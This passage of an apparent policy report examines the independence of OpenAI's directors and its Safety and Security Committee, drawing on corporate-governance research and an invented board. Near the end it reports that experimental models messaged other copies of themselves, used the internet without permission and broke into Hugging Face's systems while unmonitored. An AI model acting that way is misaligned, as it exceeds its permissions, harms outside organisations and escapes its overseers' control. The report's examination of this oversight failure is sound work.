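A more specific complaint concerns the agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI, which barred him from disparaging the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post, estimated that more than 500 former staff might have signed such agreements and found only five who had publicly reported their release. It named Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and argued that people bound by such agreements would be hard to trust as evaluators or regulators of AI. OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it was releasing former employees from these obligations unless they were mutual.

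Christiano confirmed after his appointment that he had signed the standard agreement. One commenter took his earlier public silence about it as a sign that he might be slow to blow the whistle in future, but found his lengthy explanation reasonable. Critics had also worried that OpenAI could make a former employee's shares worthless if that person broke the agreement, but it could not use that threat against someone with no shares.

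An agreement like this could matter if a director lost a vote on something serious and wanted to resign and tell the public why, though it would not stop him from asking hard questions in a private meeting or voting to halt a model. The Foundation should confirm in writing that no old agreement limits what Christiano may say. He will still have a director's ordinary duty of confidentiality, so the Foundation should also explain what he could disclose if he resigned over safety.

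The *OpenAI Report Card* is more critical of OpenAI than of Christiano. It calls his appointment the bare minimum because OpenAI made it about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. It also suggests that OpenAI may have appointed him for public relations after the Hugging Face attack. That may be right, but OpenAI's motive doesn't determine whether Christiano is a good director.

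### Why managers may tell a tough board less

Independence can also leave a board with too little information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which directors both advise and supervise the chief executive. If he tells them more about a plan, they can give him better advice, but they also become better able to block it. He therefore has less reason to be open with directors who are likely to block the plan.

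Suppose, for illustration, that the chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 30 when the directors block a plan. The directors can block a plan only if they know about its problems.

| | Friendly board | Tough board |
|---|---|---|
| His gain from the board's advice | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an informed board blocks the plan | 20% | 40% |
| His average loss from blocked plans | 6 | 12 |
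| Net result if he tells the board | Gains 4 | Loses 2 |
| His best choice | Tell | Keep quiet |

The friendly board learns about every plan and blocks a fifth of them. The tough board's members are more willing to say no, but they block nothing because they never hear about the plans. A company could therefore weaken supervision by replacing friendly directors with tougher ones.

But this depends on the chief executive controlling what the directors know. If he keeps quiet and they find out from someone else, he gets no advice and still faces a 40% chance of a block, an average loss of 12. Telling them himself leaves him only 2 worse off. He should therefore be open whenever the chance of discovery is above one in six. Even a fairly unreliable second source of information would change his mind, which is a strong argument for giving a tough board its own staff and outside testers rather than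 making it friendlier.

Adams and Ferreira also consider countries such as Germany, where one board works with management and another supervises it. Tougher supervision is less likely to backfire under that system, because the chief executive can get advice without going to his supervisors. OpenAI also has two boards, but they overlap so heavily that Altman cannot confide in one without informing the other.

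### What happened when companies added outsiders

It is hard to learn how outside directors affect performance by comparing companies that have many with companies that have few. A company in trouble might bring in outsiders to reassure its investors, and the outsiders would then seem to have caused the trouble. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) gets around this problem by using new American rules from the early 2000s, which required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees. Companies whose committees fell short in 2000 had to change their boards, while others already complied. The paper uses this difference to estimate how adding outsiders affected performance up to 2005.

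"When Are Outside Directors Effective?" estimated how hard it was for an outsider to understand each company, based on how many stock analysts followed it, how much their profit forecasts disagreed, and how wrong the forecasts turned out to be. After adding outside directors, companies that were easy to understand did better and those that were hard to understand did worse, so an average over all the companies would have hidden both effects.

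Outside directors probably find it especially hard to learn what they need to know about an AI developer. Even its own researchers do not fully understand why a new model behaves as it does, and much of what they know is confidential. But the study measured performance by profits, market value and stock returns. If OpenAI's directors delayed a lucrative model because it was dangerous, they would score badly on all three measures while doing what the mission requires. The study is therefore better evidence about how outsiders struggle than about whether OpenAI should have fewer of them.

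Companies can also make themselves easier to understand. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, studied companies that had to add independent directors when a later rule required a majority of the board to be independent, and found that these companies became more transparent. This suggests that managers do not always respond to tougher boards by hiding information, perhaps because the new directors insist on better reports.

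#### Directors who know the industry

Independence and expertise can go together. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) studied independent directors who had worked in the company's industry. Companies with such directors on their audit committees manipulated reported earnings less, and companies with more of them on their pay committees overpaid chief executives less. Boards with more of them were also more likely to fire a chief executive for poor performance. These findings support having someone like Christiano on the board, since he left OpenAI years ago but understands the work.

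Dass, Kini, Nanda and colleagues (2014) found in *Board Expertise* that directors from industries that supplied or bought from the company's own were associated with higher company value, especially where information was hard to get. This finding gives some support to OpenAI's choice of directors who run companies that use its models, although a director from a related industry may not do business with the company itself.

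The best warning against favoring expertise over independence comes from banking. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards. But the extra money went mainly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, which suited the lenders better than the shareholders. Companies with investment bankers on their boards issued more bonds and made worse acquisitions. Some of the benefit of the bankers' expertise and influence seems to have gone to banks.

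A board should therefore look closely at expert directors who sell services in their own field. Just as a banker might steer a company toward more loans, Kolter could steer OpenAI toward more of the testing that Gray Swan offers, even where a different safeguard would do more good. There is no evidence that he has done this. The SSC could check by asking an expert with no testing business whether its priorities make sense.

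There is still a case for independent directors. In *Board Reforms and Firm Value*, Fauver, Hung, Li and colleagues (2017) studied reforms in 41 countries and found that those promoting independent boards and audit committees raised companies' value. The gains were larger where the reforms let companies depart from the rules if they explained why. OpenAI could likewise publish its reasons for any exception it makes for an expert.

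### Whether supervising the mission requires knowing AI

At the Musk trial, Microsoft lawyer Randall Jackson tried to discredit David Schizer, a former law school dean who testified for Musk about charity governance, by pointing out that he knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was paid $1,500 an hour as a witness, but he had also run a charity with more than a thousand employees.

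Schizer is right about much of a director's job. If Altman wrongly tells the directors that a model does not need a safety review, they can recognise the problem without knowing how the model works. They can also notice that a report arrived late, that managers ignored a warning, or that nobody looked for a better price before signing a contract. Schizer testified that a charity's directors should dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, and a general with no background in AI might do this better than a brilliant researcher who hates confrontation.

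But he was talking about the duties of a board, and the SSC also has to make technical decisions. A director with no technical training can find out whether a safety review took place, but will find it much harder to tell whether the review was any good. Suppose the reviewers gave a model ten minutes for each task and concluded that it could not break into a bank's computers. An expert would ask what it could do in ten hours, while someone who only checked that the review had happened would approve the release.

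Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. That was before Kolter and Christiano joined. Her point concerns the mix of people on the board and does not conflict with Schizer's argument. The board needs some directors who will press managers for a straight answer and at least one who can tell whether the answer makes technical sense.

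If only one director has technical expertise, the others will tend to defer to her, and she may effectively decide every technical question. A personal or financial tie that would be harmless if she had just one of eleven equal votes then matters much more. Christiano's appointment helps even if he never disagrees with Kolter, because each can check the other's reasoning and take over when the other has a conflict of interest.

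### Getting expert advice without giving experts a vote

The Foundation could also hire experts to advise the directors. A researcher with a fixed salary, no Group shares and a boss on the SSC would have far less to lose from a delay than a Group employee. She could read the test results before a meeting and give the directors questions to ask. If the SSC needed knowledge that only recent OpenAI staff have, it could interview them without giving them any authority.

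Outside testers are another source of technical expertise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months there investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception and cheating.

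Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. The pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but praises the choice of testers. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

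That last right could especially help directors with no technical background. They may not understand the finding, but they can see that the company refused to confirm it and ask why. They need to hear about it promptly, though. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others signed in September 2026, includes "prompt and unfiltered communication" with a company's board. An attorney general could ask whether the four organisations can contact the SSC without going through Altman's staff.

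#### How independent the advisers need to be

Outside experts can also have conflicts of interest. The open letter rejects evaluators that have other significant business with the developer or accept payment that depends on their findings. Goodfire may be a borderline case, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings could still be accurate and useful, but the SSC should not treat them as a substitute for an independent audit.

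Brundage and colleagues suggest stricter rules for the people who lead an audit than for those who help. A lead auditor should own no direct equity in the company and should disclose indirect interests, such as an index fund that holds its shares. Other team members may own equity if they disclose it. Someone who recently worked for the company could take on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. These rules keep responsibility with a person who has no direct stake, while letting the team use the expertise of people with closer ties to the company.

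The ban on equity may be hard to apply to people who have just left a private company, since they cannot always sell their shares quickly. The lead auditor could also become a front for an assistant who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

They also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. Rules in other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few leading AI developers that the limit for AI auditors may have to be higher. OpenAI's share of Gray Swan's revenue matters for the same reason. At 2%, Kolter would have little financial reason to worry about upsetting OpenAI's managers, but at 40%, the SSC should rely much less on Gray Swan's work and Kolter should have no involvement in the contract.

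Any such rules also need to cover past and near-future ties. The employment question in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's written standard, covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

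The same questions apply to directors, because an AI researcher on the SSC could own no shares and still hope for a job at the company, as could one of Anthropic's trustees. The Foundation could require its directors to report any job talks immediately and to wait a set period before taking a job at the Group.

Bak-Coleman describes another compromise from medicine. When American heart associations write treatment guidelines, an expert with a tie to a drug or device company may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations the tie affects. This rule would suit some of the SSC's work, though a respected expert can sway a meeting without voting. The committee could instead let her explain the evidence and answer questions, then ask her to leave while the others discuss what to do.

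## Ruling on each director and choosing a remedy

Once a board knows all its directors' ties, it has to decide who may vote on what. It should rule on each director separately for each decision, because a tie that is harmless in one vote can disqualify the director from another.

The nominating committee can start by naming the decision and its likely outcomes, such as releasing a model now or holding it for six months. It then works out how each outcome would affect each director's money, job and firm, and anyone whose goodwill the director needs. If an outsider who knew those facts would reasonably worry that these effects would sway a director's vote, that director does not vote. The committee records its ruling and reasons so that an attorney general can check them later.

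### An invented board of seven

Suppose an AI developer has $40 billion in revenue, is worth $500 billion and has a mission-only rule like the Group's. The table shows how its seven directors would fare under the stock exchanges' fixed thresholds and in two particular votes.

| Director | Exchange thresholds | Release of a model | $10 billion chip contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chief executive | Fails | Fails | Not independent |
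| B: runs a software firm with $400 million in revenue that buys $6 million of the developer's models a year | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| C: owns 1% of the chip supplier and has no role there | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| D: retired official who receives $300,000 a year in director's fees, half in shares | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| E: professor whose start-up has $5 million in revenue and sold the developer $150,000 of testing | Passes | Fails | Passes |
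| F: employee who left five years ago and owns no equity | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| G: charity executive with no ties and no technical knowledge | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The software firm's $6 million is below both the NYSE limit of $8 million and the Nasdaq limit, which is $2 billion because the developer receives the money. The chip investor neither works for the supplier nor controls it, so no limit applies to its contract. The retired official's fees do not count. The start-up's $150,000 is below the limits of $1 million at the NYSE and $250,000 at Nasdaq, though the professor would have failed the $120,000 pay test if she had done the work herself as a consultant.

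If the board's general finding raises no other objection, the developer can accurately say that six of its seven directors are independent.

#### The model release

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help people attack power stations, and the board must choose between releasing it immediately and delaying it for six months. A strict independence standard makes sense here because the harm could be permanent and the people at risk have no vote. The committee should exclude anyone whose judgment could be compromised by the outcome, a rule close to the wording of the California memorandum.

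The head of the software firm may expect the new model to raise his firm's sales by 5%, or $20 million a year. The chip investor also has a reason to dislike delays. If a delay led the developer to cut its chip order by $1 billion, half of which would have been profit for the supplier, her share of the lost profit would be $5 million.

The retired official has received shares for four years and now owns $600,000 worth. A 10% fall in the share price would cost him $60,000, a fifth of his annual fee. The professor would be judging her own firm's work if it had tested this model. Even if it hadn't, the managers who decide on the firm's next contract probably want the model released.

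That leaves the former employee and the charity executive. Both can vote, but only the former employee can tell whether the tests were any good, so in practice he may decide the matter alone.

The developer could easily satisfy this test by paying the retired official in cash, though the test may seem too strict for someone who might never risk his reputation for $60,000.

#### The chip contract

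Only one of the six directors, the chip investor, is excluded because of the chip contract. If the developer overpays the supplier by $1 billion, her share of the supplier's extra profit is $10 million before tax. The retired official loses about $1,200, because the overpayment lowers the developer's value by 0.2%.

Delaware law makes the same distinction. Klehr Harrison notes that a gain shared by stockholders generally is not by itself a conflict. The retired official's shares disqualify him from the vote on the release, but they also give him a reason to bargain hard over the price of chips, which makes him a slightly better judge of that price.

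The other four have no obvious reason to favour the supplier. The chief executive isn't independent, but if she has no stake in the supplier she is disinterested in the contract and could vote on it too.

A vote to dismiss the chief executive would need new rulings. The committee would have to ask whether the former employee used to work for her, and whether she personally approves the professor's contracts.

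### What each remedy costs

When a director fails, the committee can choose from several remedies.

| Remedy | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some loss of privacy | Nobody with power responds |
| Recusal | The director's vote and knowledge | Too few directors remain |
| Selling holdings | Tax and any later gains | The director still wants a job there, or relatives own shares |
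| Waiting period | Expertise goes out of date | Friendships and ambitions last longer |
| Foundation-only seat | Less knowledge of the business | Too few such directors to win a vote |
| Separate counsel and staff | Fees and slower decisions | Managers withhold facts, or directors ignore the advice |
| New rules on appointment or removal | A bad director is harder to replace | The new appointer has its own agenda |

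Disclosure is worth requiring in every case, but it works best when the people who read it can act on it. A listed company's shareholders can vote against a director whose ties worry them, while at the Foundation only the other directors or an attorney general can respond.

#### Recusal and the loss of a quorum

Recusal works well for the chip contract, because six directors remain, but badly for the release. Under Delaware's usual rules, a board of seven needs four directors present for a quorum, the minimum for a valid meeting, and only two would remain if the five who failed the strict test left the room.

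The five could stay and not vote. *DE SB21*, the Delaware General Assembly's 2025 amendment, still lets a board count conflicted directors towards its quorum. But a decision normally needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so the other two could not reach a majority of seven, and each abstention would in effect be a vote against their proposal.

If managers may release a model unless the board stops them, a board that cannot decide has allowed the release. The rules should instead prohibit release until enough eligible directors have approved it.

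A committee can avoid the quorum problem. Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21* explains that when most directors have a conflict in a transaction, the safe harbour requires approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors. That rule does not cover model releases, but a board could use the same arrangement for them. On the invented board, the former employee and the charity executive would just meet the minimum, so the committee would be one member short if either fell ill.

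OpenAI already has a committee of this kind, the SSC. The California memorandum requires the Foundation and the Group to sign a contract that gives the SSC an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety. The committee still has to check each member before each important vote, because a small committee loses its quorum even sooner than a full board.

#### Removing the tie

Selling shares or ending a contract is often better than recusal because the director can then take part in every decision. If the developer paid the retired official entirely in cash and he sold his $600,000 of shares, he could vote on releases. If the professor's start-up gave up its work for the developer, it would lose 3% of its revenue, but she could vote on models the start-up had not tested.

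Those two changes would raise the number of directors who can vote on a release from two to four, which is a quorum. They would also give the former employee a colleague who understands the tests. The chip investor could sell her stake too, although the tax bill might be large. The head of the software firm has no easy remedy, because he would have to leave his job or move his products to another developer's models.

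A sale has to end the director's financial interest in the shares. If the retired official puts his shares in a trust for his children, he still has the same reason to want a high price. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, so the board should settle the terms of any sale before it appoints someone, while it can still choose another candidate.

#### Waiting periods

Waiting periods suit former employees, but in AI a board loses a lot of expertise by waiting. The former employee on the invented board left in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A five-year wait would have kept him off the board until now, while the exchanges' three-year rule would have let him join in 2024.

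Under the NYSE test, someone who has served as interim chief executive can count as independent immediately afterwards. This helps a company find an emergency replacement, but it also means that a person who ran the developer last month might be asked to review her own decisions.

A second waiting period should apply after a director leaves the board. *Beyond Beholden* (Lin 2019) challenges the usual focus on past favours and fear of retaliation. The full article (Lin 2021) describes how controlling shareholders later reward "independent" directors with senior jobs and other board seats. A two-year bar on working for the company would make such rewards less attractive.

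#### Seats on the Foundation's board alone

OpenAI's two Foundation-only directors satisfy its agreements but cannot outvote the other nine, who also sit on the Group's board. If four of those nine left the Group's board and stayed at the Foundation, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would serve only there. Those six could remove a Group director without voting on a fellow member of the Group's board. The Group would have five directors and would probably want to recruit more.

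The drawback is that more of the Foundation's directors would know the business only from papers and briefings. Kolter and Christiano's roles as observers at the Group reduce this problem. But a separate seat would not remove a financial tie like the chip investor's, because she would have the same $10 million interest in favouring her supplier whichever board she sat on.

#### Lawyers and staff of their own

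Directors who disagree with management need help making their case. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that many directors work part-time and rely on managers for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. An internal audit team can fill that role if it reports to the directors.

The NYSE's rules for pay committees are a useful model for safety committees. A listed company's pay committee can hire its own lawyers and consultants, and the company must pay for them. Before choosing an adviser, the committee must consider how much of the adviser's revenue comes from the company and whether the adviser owns its stock or has ties to its executives. It may still choose an adviser who isn't independent. The NYSE does not require anything similar for a safety committee.

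OpenAI particularly needs separate lawyers because its two organisations have contracts with each other. If they disagree about how much staff and technology the Group must supply, the California Attorney General's memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide. Suppose the SSC asks for 20 researchers and the Group offers five. Nine of the Foundation directors who would settle the dispute are also responsible for the Group's budget. A lawyer who works only for the Foundation could at least tell them how strong the Foundation's position is.

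Good advisers can't help directors who ignore them. Schuett and colleagues describe how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Their resignations were honourable but left the company with even less independent advice. Advisers' warnings should therefore go to directors who can stop a project.

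### Directors who owe their seats to a controlling shareholder

Under any of those remedies, the director still owes the seat to somebody who can take it away. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) argues that this is a serious problem even when a director has no other tie to the controlling shareholder.

A controlling shareholder can sell the company overpriced goods or buy out the other investors at too low a price. The law often relies on independent directors to prevent this, but the controlling shareholder decides whether they join the board and stay on it. It can decline to renominate a difficult director and give some other reason, so it doesn't need to threaten anyone. Directors may also feel grateful to it for their seats. The investors who lose money from a bad deal can't reward directors who resist it or remove those who approve it.

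Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that directors also care about their integrity and their legal duties. They cite studies from several countries, including Korea and India, which suggest that ordinary independent directors can raise the value of controlled companies. Courts and regulators should still hesitate to trust these directors alone with the controlling shareholder's own deals.

Bebchuk and Hamdani's remedy is a few "enhanced-independence directors", who answer at least partly to investors other than the controlling shareholder. Those investors can have a role when a director is first appointed, comes up for re-election or faces removal, and the rules can give them no say, a veto or the whole decision at each stage. Under one version that Bebchuk and Hamdani favour, both sides must agree on the first appointment. The other investors can then re-elect the director without the controlling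 shareholder's consent, and the controlling shareholder cannot remove the director alone.

A company would have at least two of these directors but never a majority. They would have special powers only when the controlling shareholder had a conflict of interest, so the shareholder could still set the ordinary strategy.

Several countries have tried parts of this:

- From 1976 the American Stock Exchange let companies list shares with weaker votes if the holders of those shares could elect at least a quarter of the board.
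- Italy reserves at least one seat for a candidate from the minority shareholders' list.
- Britain adopted rules in 2014 that required separate approval from the other shareholders, but if they refused, a company could hold a second vote at least 90 days later in which a simple majority of all shareholders was enough.
- Israel requires at least two outside directors. The other shareholders can veto their appointment and later re-elect them over the controlling shareholder's objection, up to a total of nine years.

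Strampelli (2021) extends the idea in *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies* by comparing legal systems, and Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) build on it. Delaware has moved in the other direction with a 2025 amendment that gives more legal weight to approval by ordinary independent directors, even if a controlling shareholder chose them.

The main practical doubt is whether outside investors will use their power. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite research which found that Israeli institutional investors did not vote on directors even when they could have blocked a candidate. They argue that the power can still deter the worst behaviour, because investors may act when enough money is at stake. Deterrence is plausible for a large fraud but less so for a steady series of small favours.

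### When the controlling shareholder is a charity

The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors, so they depend on it for their seats, just as Bebchuk and Hamdani describe. If the Group listed on the NYSE, its nominating committee might not have to vet them, since the exchange exempts seats that a third party has a legal right to fill. But giving investors more power would help with only some of OpenAI's conflicts.

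Having investors elect directors could help with a purely financial decision. If the Foundation demanded far more free staff than it needed, the Group's investors would bear most of the cost, and directors who answered to them would have a reason to object. It would be a mistake for a decision about releasing a model, because the mission-only rule would require these directors to ignore investors' returns, and they would then have to ask the same investors to re-elect them.

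The public needs protection in a vote on safety but has no shares. An attorney general could represent the public by holding a veto over the appointment and removal of two SSC members. California's memorandum already lets the Attorney General hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain major changes, so funding need not be an obstacle. But attorneys general are politicians with many other duties, and a veto would give Bonta influence over the board of OpenAI, which he is currently suing.

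An outside panel of, say, scientists and retired judges would be less political, but someone would have to choose its members, and they would need a reason to keep paying attention after the first appointments.

Another difference is that OpenAI's boards overlap, so the Group's directors depend mostly on one another, whereas the directors Bebchuk and Hamdani describe depend on a powerful outsider. The Group's directors may have less to fear from a domineering owner than from the awkwardness of voting against someone who will later vote on them.

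A fixed term would help without requiring an outside voter. Bebchuk and Hamdani point out that limits on terms and early removal can weaken a controlling shareholder's hold even if nobody else gains power. The Foundation could appoint SSC members for a single six-year term and remove them early only for stated reasons, with notice to both attorneys general. A member who could not be reappointed would have no reason to please the people who make reappointments. The drawback is that the Foundation might have to keep a lazy or mistaken member for years, which seems acceptable for two or three seats but not for a whole board.

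Directors with more secure seats might also be harder to work with. Bebchuk and Hamdani answer that harmony isn't worth much when interests really conflict. An outspoken director also doesn't have to be hostile. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned about the industry but also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took the risks.

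A charity can also reward directors through grants, which a check of business ties would miss. Lin argues that the danger of later rewards depends on how many organisations the controlling shareholder runs and how concentrated its decision-making is. The Foundation has few companies in which to offer jobs, but it makes large grants. The charity executive on the invented board has no ties today. If her charity applied to the developer's parent for a $20 million grant, she would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting the parent's directors. The committee should then rule on her again.

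### A model standard

The wording below is the author's synthesis. No exchange, court or attorney general has adopted it, and a committee could reasonably choose different numbers. OpenAI could put it in the Group's corporate governance guidelines, and the Foundation could adopt the same text for its own board.

1. The board rules on every director once a year, and again before each major contract or safety decision. The director concerned does not take part.
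2. Directors list their household's investments, jobs, business dealings, grant applications and close relationships with executives, investors, suppliers, customers and rivals. They report changes within ten days.
3. A director is not independent of management if she worked for either organisation in the last three years, shares a private business with an executive, or depends on one for income or career.
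4. On a contract, a director does not vote if her household could gain or lose in a way that stockholders generally would not.
5. On a safety decision, a director does not vote if the outcome could change her household's wealth by more than $10,000 or materially affect an organisation she runs. Company stock counts.
6. No director votes on evidence that she or her firm produced. She may explain it and answer questions.
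7. A director who may not vote leaves before the others deliberate. If fewer than three eligible directors remain, the model stays unreleased until the board appoints more.
8. Eligible directors choose their own lawyers and technical advisers, and the company pays.
9. Outside directors receive only cash for their service. For two years after leaving, they take no job with either organisation, and no charity they run takes a new grant.
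10. The board publishes each director's ties, the ruling and the reasons every year, and sends the full record to the attorneys general.

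## Checking whether the board acts independently

A director's ties help to predict how she will vote, but her past votes are more direct evidence of independence. A director who passes every test of independence can still approve everything management proposes. Ties also don't always prevent a director from opposing management. D'Angelo ran a company that depended on OpenAI when he voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. At OpenAI, the SSC's votes are probably the most revealing, because it can halt a release that would make the Group money.

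### What counts as evidence

A decision is good evidence of independence only if it would probably have gone differently without the directors. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on 1 March, and on 20 February the engineers tell managers that it won't be ready until April. If the Safety and Security Committee then asks for a month's delay, the managers will happily agree. The minutes will show that the committee delayed the model by a month, even though it would have been delayed anyway.

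| Conduct | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Managers wanted to go ahead and argued for it | Managers had already lost interest in the plan |
| Delay | It lasts until managers fix a stated problem | The schedule had already slipped |
| Condition | Managers had to change the product or pay for a safeguard | Managers would have met it anyway |
| Dissent | A director votes no and records her reasons | A director voices doubts, then votes yes |
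| Commissioned review | The directors choose the investigators and see the findings first | Managers choose the investigators and edit the report |
| Costly decision | The directors knew the cost when they voted | Managers made the decision and told the directors later |

A board can influence managers even if it rarely refuses anything. If managers know that the Safety and Security Committee will reject a model that fails a certain test, they will fix the model or drop it before the committee meets. Directors can also argue for changes in private and then approve the revised plan unanimously. To tell such a board from a passive one, anyone checking has to compare what managers first proposed with what the directors approved.

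### The SSC's powers and members

The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory committee to OpenAI's full board, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and five of OpenAI's technical leaders. Nakasone joined in June.

That September OpenAI turned the SSC into an oversight committee chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Peters reported for The Verge that managers would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. Under the 2025 agreements, the committee was to have the right to approve the Group's safety decisions. But Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview Fortune published, that the agreements largely confirmed the powers the committee already had.

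Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee has five members, three of whom (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) are also directors of the Group. If it decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need the support of one of those three to halt a model. The document in which the Foundation's board set out the committee's authority is not public.

### Kolter's testimony

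On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified at the Musk trial that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the SSC had also held up models many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, relies on this testimony in rating OpenAI "compliant" with its promise that the SSC can require safety measures.

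Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers submit. He was describing his own work, but he was under oath. The delays caused by questions are also encouraging, although they might only mean that managers sent incomplete papers.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, when, why or for how long. Both formal requests could date from before the October 2025 restructuring, in which case they don't show how the committee works under the agreements. A two-day delay to finish a report would do OpenAI little harm, while a three-month delay might let a competitor release first. It also matters whether the committee made its two requests in ten reviews or in a hundred.

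The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it has asked only for things they didn't mind giving. The California memorandum lets the SSC require a measure, but Kolter's word "requested" leaves it unclear whether the committee has ever done so. If managers have agreed to every request, its power to overrule them may be untested.

Some invented numbers show how much the missing details matter. Suppose a checker initially gives the committee a 50% chance of being independent. She thinks an independent committee would have a 90% chance of making at least two formal requests by now, and a deferential one a 50% chance, since managers may welcome a delay they already need. Kolter's testimony should then raise her estimate that the committee is independent to about 64%.

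Suppose instead that the records show managers fought one of the delays, which cost the Group $100 million. If she thinks there was a 60% chance of finding such a case at an independent committee and a 5% chance at a deferential one, her estimate should rise from 50% to about 92%.

### The Hugging Face incident

Kolter testified too early to cover what was probably the committee's hardest test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an experimental model first left a message for other copies of itself on the day he testified, which it was not supposed to be able to do.

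OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests of their hacking skills. The break-in began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw a model using the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The models caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests.

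#### What the committee knew

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether anyone told the SSC about these problems before the break-in. The committee probably did not have the full story, because OpenAI says even the leaders who handled the early-July outage did not understand what the internal team had seen in May. If so, the failure would be that the committee got its information from badly informed managers, not that it ignored a warning.

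OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Any director on the Safety and Security Committee could have asked whether the company's monitoring covered its most dangerous tests, and the committee's minutes should show whether anyone did.

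The incident alone does not show that OpenAI's board is worse than its competitors'. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during testing, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

#### The committee's part in the investigation

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and regularly briefing the committee on new controls. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) much the same. A week later OpenAI promised to go through the completed review with the committee.

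The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings. The AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. The review was a serious effort, but OpenAI's account suggests that management ran it and chose the outside experts. By contrast, a committee of directors hired the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal. The Safety and Security Committee's "oversight" could mean anything from setting the scope and questioning investigators in private to listening to a weekly presentation. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it summarised the findings on 26 August.

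Official inquiries may eventually provide the missing evidence. Bonta was already investigating by early September, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and his November lawsuit could lead to disclosure of the SSC's papers because the Foundation is a defendant. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

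### The release of GPT-6 Astra

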